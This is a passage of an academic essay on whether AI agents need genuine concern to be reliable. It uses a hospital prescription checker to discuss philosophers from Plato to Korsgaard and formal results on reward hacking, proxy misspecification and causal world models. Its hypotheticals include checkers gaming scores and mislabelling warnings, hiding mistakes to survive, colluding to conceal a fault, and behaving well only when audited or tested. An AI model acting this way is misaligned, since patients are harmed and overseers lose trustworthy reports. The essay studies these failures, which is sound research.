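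Smith's argument bears more directly on the hospital than Haugeland's does. Suppose a patient's record lists no known allergies, but a nurse's note from last year describes a rash after penicillin. A checker that cares about the patient treats the record only as evidence about her, so it has a reason to look into the discrepancy. For the same reason, it would treat a pharmacist's confirmation as evidence that a warning helped, not as the purpose of sending one. In this setting, Smith's demand that a system care about the difference between appearance and reality means that it must care about the difference between the proxy and the purpose.

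Smith's forecasts for AI have held up less well. Mitchell, who agrees with him, now lists gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, the prediction of protein structures and fluent conversation as achievements of reckoning. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgment. But without an independent way to tell which situations those are, a critic may suspect that a task gets relabelled as reckoning as soon as a machine can do it. Besides, the indifferent expert has the skill to notice that two records disagree, and would probably spot the nurse's note if it looked. Smith's argument still explains why it might not look. Searching old notes takes effort, and an agent with no concern for the patient has no reason to make that effort in a hospital that pays only for interaction warnings.

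### Beings that can cease to exist

Enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind, treats thinking as an outgrowth of what living things do to stay alive. On this view, an agent must have a stake in its own survival. Hans Jonas gave the classic version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), where he compared organisms with machines that steer themselves towards a target. Such a machine still exists when it isn't running, but an organism must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings, and if it stops for long it ceases to exist. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence in a way that no such machine is.

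Thompson (2011) summarises the idea by describing living as "sense-making in precarious conditions". The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food because the bacterium will die without it, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry alone. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace this approach to the theory of autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed to describe systems that continually produce their own components. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production separates living from dying but does not explain how things can go better or worse for a creature. For that, the creature must also register how close it is to the limits of survival and act to move away from them, which he called adaptivity.

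Things matter only to a being that has to act to stay in existence, because things can go well or badly only for such a being. Present AI systems don't do this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* adds that a language model does nothing between inputs, so it has no ongoing activity to disturb, and that if it writes "that makes me feel anxious", nothing has changed in how it functions.

That description suits a chatbot better than an agent. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes agents that combine a language model with software for planning, memory and tool use, and that pursue complex tasks over long periods. If such an agent records a failure in its memory and works differently the next day, its functioning has changed, even though its existence was never in danger.

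Some philosophers also doubt that thought depends on a living body. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) argues that a highly sophisticated thinker could in principle have no senses. This weakens the case for requiring a body more than the case for requiring mortality, since a thinker without senses could still die.

The more serious difficulty is that a stake in its own survival might not make an agent care about anyone else. Sugar matters to the bacterium, but it doesn't follow that other organisms do. Barrett finds that enactive theorists have left the nature of value ambiguous. Their original framework ruled out only what would destroy the organism, and it is unclear whether later versions also give organisms positive purposes. Neither version gives one organism a reason to protect another. People also care about things their own survival doesn't require, as when they plant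 trees for their great-grandchildren.

Engineers might be able to build a machine that has something at stake. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) sets out three requirements that an engineer could specify and inspect. An artificial agent must have a particular continuing body with its own history, it must take part in language with others, and its continued existence must be precarious. Existing language agents that play strategic games meet only the second requirement, while computer models of autopoiesis meet the first and third. A prescription checker that met all three would have something to lose, but its designers would still have to tie that loss to harm to patients. It would also have a reason to hide its mistakes if they could end its existence.

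Still, the enactive argument explains a difference that Haugeland's and Smith's arguments leave out. A bacterium that swims the wrong way starves, whether or not anyone is watching, but a checker whose warnings have become useless keeps running as before. The standard it fails to meet is the hospital's, so the hospital has to notice the failure and correct it.

### The ring and the shopkeeper

In the other family of arguments, the agent fully understands its task, and the question is what will keep it honest. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and predicts that both would soon behave the same way. He says people are just only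 because they can't do wrong and get away with it.

Glaucon doesn't want this to be true. He challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake, and he makes the challenge as hard as he can. He imagines an unjust man who has a perfect reputation for justice, and a just man who is thought wicked and suffers for it until he dies. This separates justice from all the rewards it normally brings.

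People who think reliability requires the right motive can accept Glaucon's reasoning about the shepherd. An agent that behaves well only for the benefits will stop when the benefits stop. To keep behaving well while wearing the ring, it needs a motivational stake in something else. One can accept this and still reject Glaucon's prediction that nobody has such a stake, which is a separate claim about human nature.

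In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who is honest because it pays. He explains his distrust of such motives in the preface. When people act rightly for reasons other than morality, he writes, the agreement between their conduct and morality is contingent and precarious, because the same motive that sometimes produces right actions will often produce wrong ones.

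Kant thought an agent needs commitment to a principle because kindness can fail. He describes a man who enjoys helping people until his own grief extinguishes his sympathy. Commitment to a principle could still move him to help. Kant's argument therefore also requires a motivational stake, but the agent doesn't have to feel it, which makes the argument easier to apply to machines.

His word "often" is open to doubt, though, because how often the shopkeeper's motive leads her to cheat depends on where she trades. If her competitors never leave and her customers talk to one another, she may never cheat anyone in her whole career.

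### Chess for sweets

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) describes a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is always difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but MacIntyre observes that as long as sweets are the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat and no reason not to, provided the cheating succeeds.

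MacIntyre hopes that the child will come to value what he calls the internal goods of chess, such as analytical skill, strategic imagination and a certain kind of competitive intensity. Nobody can get these goods by cheating, for example by moving a piece while the opponent is out of the room. Once the child wants them, cheating is self-defeating rather than a way to beat the adult.

The stake in MacIntyre's chess example is motivational, but the example is unusually favorable to the argument because the purpose of playing chess lies largely within the game. A prescription check is done for the patient, and a checker who loves pharmacology might enjoy catching rare interactions but neglect the dull ones that do most of the harm. MacIntyre accepts that great chess players can be mean-spirited, although he thinks such people depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going.

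An obvious reply is to improve the incentive. Suppose the child wins half of the honest games, so honesty earns an average bonus of 25 cents. Cheating wins every time unless the adult notices, and then the child loses the bonus and $4.50 worth of future sweets. If the adult notices with probability *d*, cheating earns 50(1 − *d*) − 450*d* cents on average. This is less than 25 cents when *d* is above 5%, so a moderately watchful adult can keep a completely uncaring child honest.

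By the same calculation, the chance of detecting cheating must exceed 5% in every game, not just on average, because a child who can tell when the adult is distracted will cheat in those games. Chess also teaches planning, which may make the child better at hiding the cheating. The adult would then have to get better at detecting it just as fast.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume had already described a person who reasons like this, the "sensible knave". The knave thinks honesty is generally the best policy, but that the wisest people follow the rule and take advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that anyone who found this convincing would be hard to answer.

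David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can benefit from becoming disposed to keep their agreements, instead of looking for chances to break them. He supposed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance though not perfectly. Others will then prefer to cooperate with those who really have this disposition. If Gauthier is right, a good enough incentive can lead an agent to acquire the motive that Kant and MacIntyre wanted. But this depends on others being able to see the disposition, because an agent that could convincingly fake it would not need to acquire it.

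### Goods that depend on more than what happens

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) explains why people care about motives even if circumstances never test them. He argues that certain goods consist in someone's readiness to provide a simpler good, such as help, across a range of circumstances. Someone who helps me only because it suits them today isn't acting as a friend, because friendship requires that they would still have helped if it had been less convenient or if I had been worse company that week. Similarly, honesty requires a readiness to tell the truth, and respect a readiness to leave people alone, even when circumstances change.

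Pettit does not require this readiness in every imaginable circumstance, since a friend need not commit murder for me. But something has to sustain it within the relevant range, and in friendship and honesty that is a disposition of the person who provides the good. A hospital patient could want the same stability across situations from safety. She wants a warning today, but she also wants it to be true that she would have been warned if her case had been on the holiday ward. On Pettit's argument, the natural source of this stability is a motivational stake.

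Pettit's own political philosophy suggests that caring may not be the only source of reliability. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that the slave of a kindly master is not free even if the master never interferes, because the master could change his mind. To be free, a person needs laws and institutions that would restrain the master whatever he felt. By this reasoning, a patient whose safety depends on a checker's goodwill is in a weak position, however sincere that goodwill is, and the hospital should want safeguards that would still work if the goodwill lapsed.

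Sincere concern can also lead an agent to act wrongly while it lasts. Barbara Herman gives an example in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). Late at night, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and sympathy prompts them to help, though the stranger may be stealing art. A committed checker could similarly approve a dangerous dose if someone sent it a moving but false account of a patient who urgently needed it.

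Good incentives and real concern both fail sometimes, but they tend to fail in different cases. If a checker cares about patients but is gullible or overcautious, it will make mistakes in cases the hospital reviews as well as those it doesn't, so an ordinary audit has a fair chance of finding them. An agent that behaves well for the sake of the reward is most likely to fail in cases the hospital doesn't review. Its audited record will be better than its real one, and the gap will be hardest to see when the agent knows which cases the hospital audits. This seems to me the best argument for wanting an agent to have the right motive, and it holds even if concern isn't more reliable overall than good incentives.

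### Thieves and unified agents

A bolder argument is that an agent without morality could not act at all. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates asks the sophist Thrasymachus whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could carry out an unjust plan if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus agrees that they could not, because they would hate each other and quarrel. Socrates then argues that injustice also sets a single person against himself and leaves him unable to act. He concludes that completely unjust people could accomplish nothing, so villains who succeed must have some justice in them.

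The thieves do need to deal fairly with one another, but not with their victims. If several AI checkers agreed to exploit the fault on the night shift and conceal it, they would have to share the credit and keep their promises to each other, and cooperating better would make things worse for the patients.

Christine Korsgaard drew on Kant to rebuild the argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She starts from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in them. An action has to come from the person as a whole, so to choose among their many impulses, they must step back and ask whether an impulse gives them a reason to act. Their answer commits them to a principle about what to do in such situations. The principle has to be general, because if it covered only this one occasion, nothing would distinguish the person from the impulse they happened to act on. Korsgaard concludes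 that an agent is unified only by principles it can endorse as laws, and she argues that these lead to morality. On her account, an agent needs a motivational stake in its own principles.

The last step is the doubtful one, and Korsgaard had already pointed out the gap herself in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A law for the will might range over the desire of the moment, the agent's whole life, or every rational being. Only the third is the moral law, and an agent who follows the second is some sort of egoist. To get from the second to the third, she argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat their own reasons as counting only for themselves.

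G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed in the same book, gave the counterexample of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his code, endorses it and resists temptations to break it, and his life may be more unified than that of many decent people. Korsgaard answered that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he must value humanity and give up the role. But this answer assumes the conclusion her argument was supposed to establish. David Enoch, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), added that even if morality were part of what it takes to be an agent, one could ask why it matters to be an agent instead of a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that part. His objection matters here because an employer such as a hospital could hire a shmagent.

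Machines raise a further problem for the argument. Plato and Korsgaard both begin with a soul full of competing impulses that something must bring into order. A single desire enslaves Plato's tyrannical man, but he is still miserable and divided because the rest of his soul wants other things. An ideal score-modeller has no competing impulses. Its principle, "Do whatever is likely to win the most confirmations", is general and applies on the night shift as well as in the daytime.

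Korsgaard's account may fit language models better, since they learn from the writing of many people and might pick up conflicting tendencies. A model that treated a patient's safety as a reason in one conversation and ignored it in the next would lack the unity she describes. But it could gain that unity by adopting any general principle, including a bad one. Unity, like choice consistency, therefore protects patients only if the principle behind it is about protecting them.

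### Acting from a principle

Recent work on AI has revived Kant's distinction between acting from a principle and merely acting in accordance with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take their version from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens of a just society act from its principles of justice. He contrasted this with a truce, in which people comply while it suits them and are ready to defect when the balance of power shifts.

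Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls objects to the truce because it is fragile. On their reading, someone acts from a principle if they would keep to it across the full range of circumstances, including when breaking it would benefit them. A machine without feelings could meet this standard in principle, although they don't believe any present system has the moral capacities they discuss. They also think a machine's commitment would be easier to test than a person's, because one could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it applied the same principles in both.

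This makes the distinction usable, but it may also make the requirement too easy to meet. The mechanisms that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say could make a machine robust enough include software that monitors an agent and blocks any forbidden action it proposes. A till that blocks overcharging would make a shop's prices robustly fair even if the shopkeeper still longed to cheat. One could reply that the shopkeeper and the till together make up the agent, but customers could rely on that agent only as long as the shopkeeper couldn't get round the till.

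Testing also has limits. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, but they set this complication aside. It is the central problem for the hospital, because a system that can distinguish tests from real work can also detect when it could misbehave without being caught. Some failures are also too rare to measure by observation. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate that safety-critical systems must meet at around one in 100 million hours of operation, which is more than 11,000 years for a single machine. Sifakis argues that judging whether an agent is trustworthy also requires evidence about how it uses what it knows, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest looking for such evidence in the model's internal representations.

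Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, is more sceptical about existing systems, although she agrees that moral agency does not require consciousness. She considers chatbots trained on human rankings of their answers. She argues that when ChatGPT declines to write something sexist, it acts at best in accordance with moral reasons, because it tracks human approval. If the rankers had preferred sexist answers, it would have produced them. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

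The man in Semler's example knows what he is avoiding. Semler infers a similar motive in ChatGPT from its training, but the inference is weak because a system trained on a score need not represent that score. Different rankings would have produced a different system, but this does not settle the matter, since a child might also have turned out differently if brought up among bigots. Semler's answer is that children go on to reflect critically on what they have learned, and that training on rankings does not seem to give machines this ability. That would be an important difference, but establishing it would require studying the machines.

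A more telling comparison would keep the trained system the same and change only what it believes the grader currently wants, as some experiments on language models do. If a checker stops sending warnings when it learns that pharmacists no longer mark them, it was working for the marks. If it continues, it may be acting out of concern for the patients, or it may be following a pattern and ignoring the new information.

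## Mathematical results on serving a measure instead of the purpose

Suppose the hospital's prescription checker has 100 units of effort to spend each night and is scored on confirmed warnings. A unit spent on common drug interactions yields 1 confirmed warning and averts 1 unit of harm. Rare interactions take longer to find but do more damage, so a unit spent on them yields 0.1 confirmed warnings and averts 5 units of harm. The highest-scoring plan is to spend all the effort on common interactions, which scores 100 and averts 100 units of harm. The best plan for patients is to spend it all on rare interactions, which scores only 10 but averts 500 units of harm.

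The hospital can fix this by awarding 50 points instead of 1 for each confirmed warning about a rare interaction, since each one averts 50 units of harm. Each unit of effort on rare interactions then earns 5 points, and every plan's score equals the harm it averts. A score-modeller will now do what is best for patients even if it has no interest in them.

Then doctors start prescribing a new drug. Its interactions aren't on the hospital's list of rare interactions, so each confirmed warning earns the ordinary 1 point. A unit of effort on these interactions would avert 20 units of harm but yield only 0.1 confirmed warnings, so the score-modeller will ignore them.

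| Where the 100 units go | Confirmed warnings | Score at 50 points per listed rare warning | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on common interactions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half on common, half on rare | 55 | 300 | 300 |
| All on rare interactions | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| All on the new drug | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |

The higher point value also lets an agent earn more by labeling common interactions as rare. An agent that did this undetected would earn 5,000 points but still avert only 100 units of harm.

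All this assumes that the agent maximises its score, which training on a score does not guarantee. A checker committed to the purpose of its task would turn to the new drug as soon as it understood the danger, whatever the effect on its score.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

Is there a kind of proxy that an agent can safely pursue without caring about anything else? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question an exact form. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value is the total reward it can expect to earn, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

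J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, π scores higher on the proxy although π′ is actually better. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a higher-scoring policy can never make things worse.

Some proxies meet this standard for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. An equivalent reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as the repaired score did before the new drug arrived. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be simpler than the true reward and still be unhackable.

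Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, rooms its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it only for the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

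The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, nine nights out of ten, averages 0.9 a night on the proxy, while a policy that cleans only the kitchen, every night, scores nothing but cleans more rooms.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two nontrivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change of policy will raise the value under one and lower it under the other. The theorem therefore applies to any set that contains a policy along with every slight variation on it. The policies that score almost as well as possible form such a set, so considering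 only those policies doesn't rule out such conflicts.

Hacking is easier to avoid with a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem states that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem needed a small correction, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that it fails if the policies differ along only one dimension. The checker's original choice between common and rare interactions is one such case. A score that rises when effort moves from common to rare interactions ranks the plans correctly, one that falls ranks them in reverse, and one that doesn't change is trivial.

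These results cover environments with finitely many situations and actions, and they concern what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever find them. They mention a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would be excellent but score poorly, and the possibility gives little reason to worry about the score.

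*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a definition of hacking meant to fit realistic cases. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing policy is hackable if optimising it leads to a worse result than that policy. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists used to spend 60 units on common interactions, 38 on rare ones and 2 on the new drug, and averted 290 units of harm in total. An agent that maximises the repaired score averts 500, so by this definition it isn't hacking, although patients on the new drug lose the little protection they had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting rewards rules out hacking in this weaker sense. That could be enough for a hospital that wants to improve on current practice, but it doesn't protect every patient.

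### Effort that nobody measures

Economists had already studied the checker's problem in human employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when employers have good measures of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the skills on the test.

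In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides its attention among tasks and bears a private cost that depends on the total attention it gives. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the strength of the incentive and β is a fixed amount. They apply the model to a building contractor. The employer can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. If α is positive, the contractor puts all its attention into finishing on time and the job is worthless. If α is negative, the contractor avoids the measured task, which is also inefficient. The best contract sets α to zero and pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

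This works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that range, don't mind how they divide their time, so they do as the employer prefers. A score-modeller has no such motive. If the hospital stopped giving points for confirmations, the score-modeller would have no reason to look for rare interactions or do anything else. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since a reward that never varies gives the training algorithm no particular behavior to strengthen. Muting the incentive therefore helps only if the agent already has another reason to work, though willingness to follow instructions would be enough.

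Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider remedies that require less of the agent. An employer can restrict how employees spend their time, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. If the hospital capped work on common interactions at 20 units, a score-modeller under the original scoring would spend the other 80 on rare ones and avert 420 units of harm. But the hospital would have to know that rare interactions needed the effort, and the cap would not help with the new drug.

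Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask model over to AI. They describe the quality of an agent's work as a list of N aspects, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent behaves as if it gave each aspect a certain weight:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for an aspect that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for an aspect that it doesn't

Here w is how much the aspect matters to the people the agent works for, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the purpose, drives the agent's behaviour. A committed checker would have λ = 0 and a score-modeller λ = 1. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation leaves out, and the overall result is worse than it could have been.

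The size of the loss depends heavily on λ. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them and weights it correctly, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The best plan splits 100 units of effort evenly. With a λ of 0.9, the agent splits them 99 to 1, and total quality falls by about 23%. With a λ of 0.5, the split is 80 to 20 and the loss is about 5%. With a λ of 0.1, the loss is only about 0.1%, so the theorem is compatible with reward hacking too small for anyone to notice.

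Wang and Huang overstate their result when they claim it holds for any method of alignment. They argue that λ must be above zero because training would be useless if agents didn't respond to evaluation. But responding to evaluation during training is different from being driven by it afterwards. If training produced a committed checker, its λ would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem shows what follows if training doesn't fully succeed, but not whether training can fully succeed.

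They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so if each tool and each pair needs checking, there are 55 aspects of quality to evaluate. A hundred tools give 5,050. If the hospital can run five checks per tool, its coverage falls from 50 out of 55 to 500 out of 5,050. This assumes that each check covers only one aspect. If the hospital could count every patient harmed, that number would reflect all the aspects, and optimising it wouldn't neglect any of them. Such counts are hard to obtain, though, because harm often appears weeks later and has several causes.

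### The vase in the robot's path

The new drug illustrates what economists and lawyers call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and covering even the cases they can foresee may cost too much. They may also be unable to express something that matters in a form a learning algorithm can use.

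Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When somebody leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase. They attribute this difference to the implied terms that law and custom add to any human contract. The worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill for damages, a bad reputation or guilt.

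In economic theory, one remedy for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its choices. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human utility function, which designers don't know how to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also doubt that designers could build in a community's norms one by one, because norms vary so much with context. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, for example, the robot may be right to break the vase. They propose instead that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrong, and give those actions a negative weight.

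Much of this proposal is modelling, which a score-modeller could do just as well. The negative weight would change the agent's conduct, but its effect depends on what triggers it. If the checker expects a penalty only when people find out, it has no reason to behave well on the unobserved holiday wards. If it gives weight to what people would think if they knew, it still has a motivational stake during the holiday. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield seem to want something like the second version, since they compare it to how people internalise shame and guilt. But the agent's stake would then be in the community's judgment rather than in the patients, and it could go wrong where the community does.

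### Mistaking means for ends

Instead of writing the reward by hand, designers can have an algorithm infer it from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. In its example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistook vegetables for her goal would keep cooking them.

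Common methods of reward learning are prone to the second kind of mistake. They show people two short stretches of behaviour and assume that people choose the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch is leading. A pharmacist might prefer a record where the checker requested a kidney test, because the test usually leads to a safer dose. A method that ignores such expectations will reward the test itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps from the same starting point and the algorithm has unlimited data, the learned reward is the long-term value people expect from each state, plus a constant.

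They use an environment with three states to show how much damage this can do. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. It can move to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, and from there to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. If the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state and M is 100, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or just under 1 per step.

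Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 points, a small fraction of the goal's 100. Staying there earns 5 points a step, while the full cycle averages about 1 point a step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay in the intermediate state forever, and its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

Two features of the environment cause this. The agent can't return to the goal often, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable only as a step towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues find both in an earlier experiment on the computer game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist their compulsions for a minute, then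 for gradually longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might keep asking for one minute, because curing the patient would end the rewards.

Their theorem about slight confusion of means and ends covers only the three-state example, and they say their definition of this confusion is probably too narrow for real systems. Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which policies are best. Their method rewards the agent for moving closer to a goal and takes that reward away when it moves back, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

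The assistant in the vegetable example might be sincerely trying to give Alice what she wants. If so, it has a stake in a mistaken version of her purpose, and its sincerity doesn't make up for the mistake. A designer who wants to build an agent that cares still has to make it care about the right thing.

### When more skill makes things worse

The same three researchers go on to ask when a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. Many arguments that AI is dangerous rest on the idea that human values are fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) explains this idea as the assumption that if someone modified an accurate description of human values and optimised the world for the modified version, the result would be worthless by the original values.

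In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, an agent that knows nothing about the environment or what people want does little good but also little harm.

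One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it is unlikely even to get a change accepted. Doing serious damage would take considerable skill, so they find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can make it both safe and useful.

This result implies that a more capable agent will be less reliable, contrary to the usual hope, but only if the agent fits the model. A central condition is that maximising an arbitrary objective would have far worse results than acting in ignorance. That is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world, but much less plausible for one that can only send warnings to a pharmacist. The model also assumes that the agent maximises its proxy exactly, which a trained system may not do. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known examples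 of reward hacking have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective.

The theorem applies equally to an agent that wants points and to one that cares deeply about a slightly mistaken idea of human welfare, because it doesn't depend on why the agent pursues its proxy. It would help if the goal weren't fixed, so that the agent treated its current idea of what people want as open to correction.

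### What a robust agent has to know

A checker that keeps protecting patients when circumstances change must have the right goal and know what the changes will do. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the second requirement in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model represents which things influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its model must be.

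The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for giving a warning and 10 for failing to warn about a patient who would bleed, and a warning always prevents the bleeding. The best rule is then to warn whenever the chance of bleeding is above 10%. An observer knows that 2% of patients with healthy kidneys would bleed and wants to find the figure for patients with failing kidneys. She tells the agent about a series of wards with increasing shares of patients with failing kidneys, but not which patients they are. If the agent begins to warn about everyone when the share passes 20%, she can work out that the missing figure is 42%, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.1.

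By repeating this with other changes, an observer can recover the rest of the model, including causes that neither she nor the agent sees directly. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. The pattern-follower may work well on an ordinary ward, but to cope with every such change, its rules would have to contain as much information as a causal model, even if nothing in it resembled one.

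The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, though it may know which change has occurred. No real system is this robust, so a real system may have only a partial model. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, and its proof covers only decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment that determine the agent's performance. The proof would not cover a checker that changed doctors' prescribing habits, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later result that extends the theorem to such cases. Related theorems have followed in *General agents contain world models* (2025) for agents that can pursue many goals, and in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) for decisions under uncertainty.

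A robust agent need not understand what matters to patients, because the model in the theorem covers only the causes of whatever the agent is trying to achieve. For a score-modeller, these are the causes of confirmations, including the pharmacists' habits, the software fault on the night shift, and pharmacology insofar as real danger makes pharmacists more likely to confirm a warning. If a patient bleeds a week later and this has no effect on any confirmation, the agent can be perfectly robust at scoring points without representing the bleeding.

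An agent that is robust at protecting patients needs a model of what harms them, but it can have that model without caring about the harm. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for any objective defined on the same environment. The knowledge that lets a committed checker prevent a bleed would also let an indifferent expert work out which dangers the hospital will never trace back to a missing warning.

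An approximate model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of hackability from rewards to an agent's model of the world, with the reward held fixed. If the set of policies is large enough, any model whose ranking of policies differs from their true ranking will place some policy above one that is actually better, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

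The same paper calculates how large such mistakes can become. Suppose the model's predictions for each step are off by at most one percentage point, and each step earns between 0 and 1 point. If an agent plans about 10 steps ahead, its model can favour one plan by up to about 0.8 points, out of a possible 10, when another plan is actually better by as much. At 100 steps, the figure is about 50 out of a possible 100. These are worst cases, and most small errors will do far less damage.

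A committed checker is as prone to these errors as a score-modeller. But if it knows its model is unreliable for the new drug, it has a reason to plan less far ahead and ask a pharmacist, because a mistake would hurt the patient. A score-modeller has a reason to ask only if the mistake might lower its score.

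## Evidence from people and institutions

The indifferent expert in the hospital understands what will harm patients but doesn't care. Psychologists have looked for people like this mainly among psychopaths, who show little empathy or guilt, and neurologists have studied patients whose decision-making worsened after a brain injury. Economists have mostly studied how ordinary people act when an institution rewards or penalizes one part of their conduct.

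### Clever people who wreck their own plans

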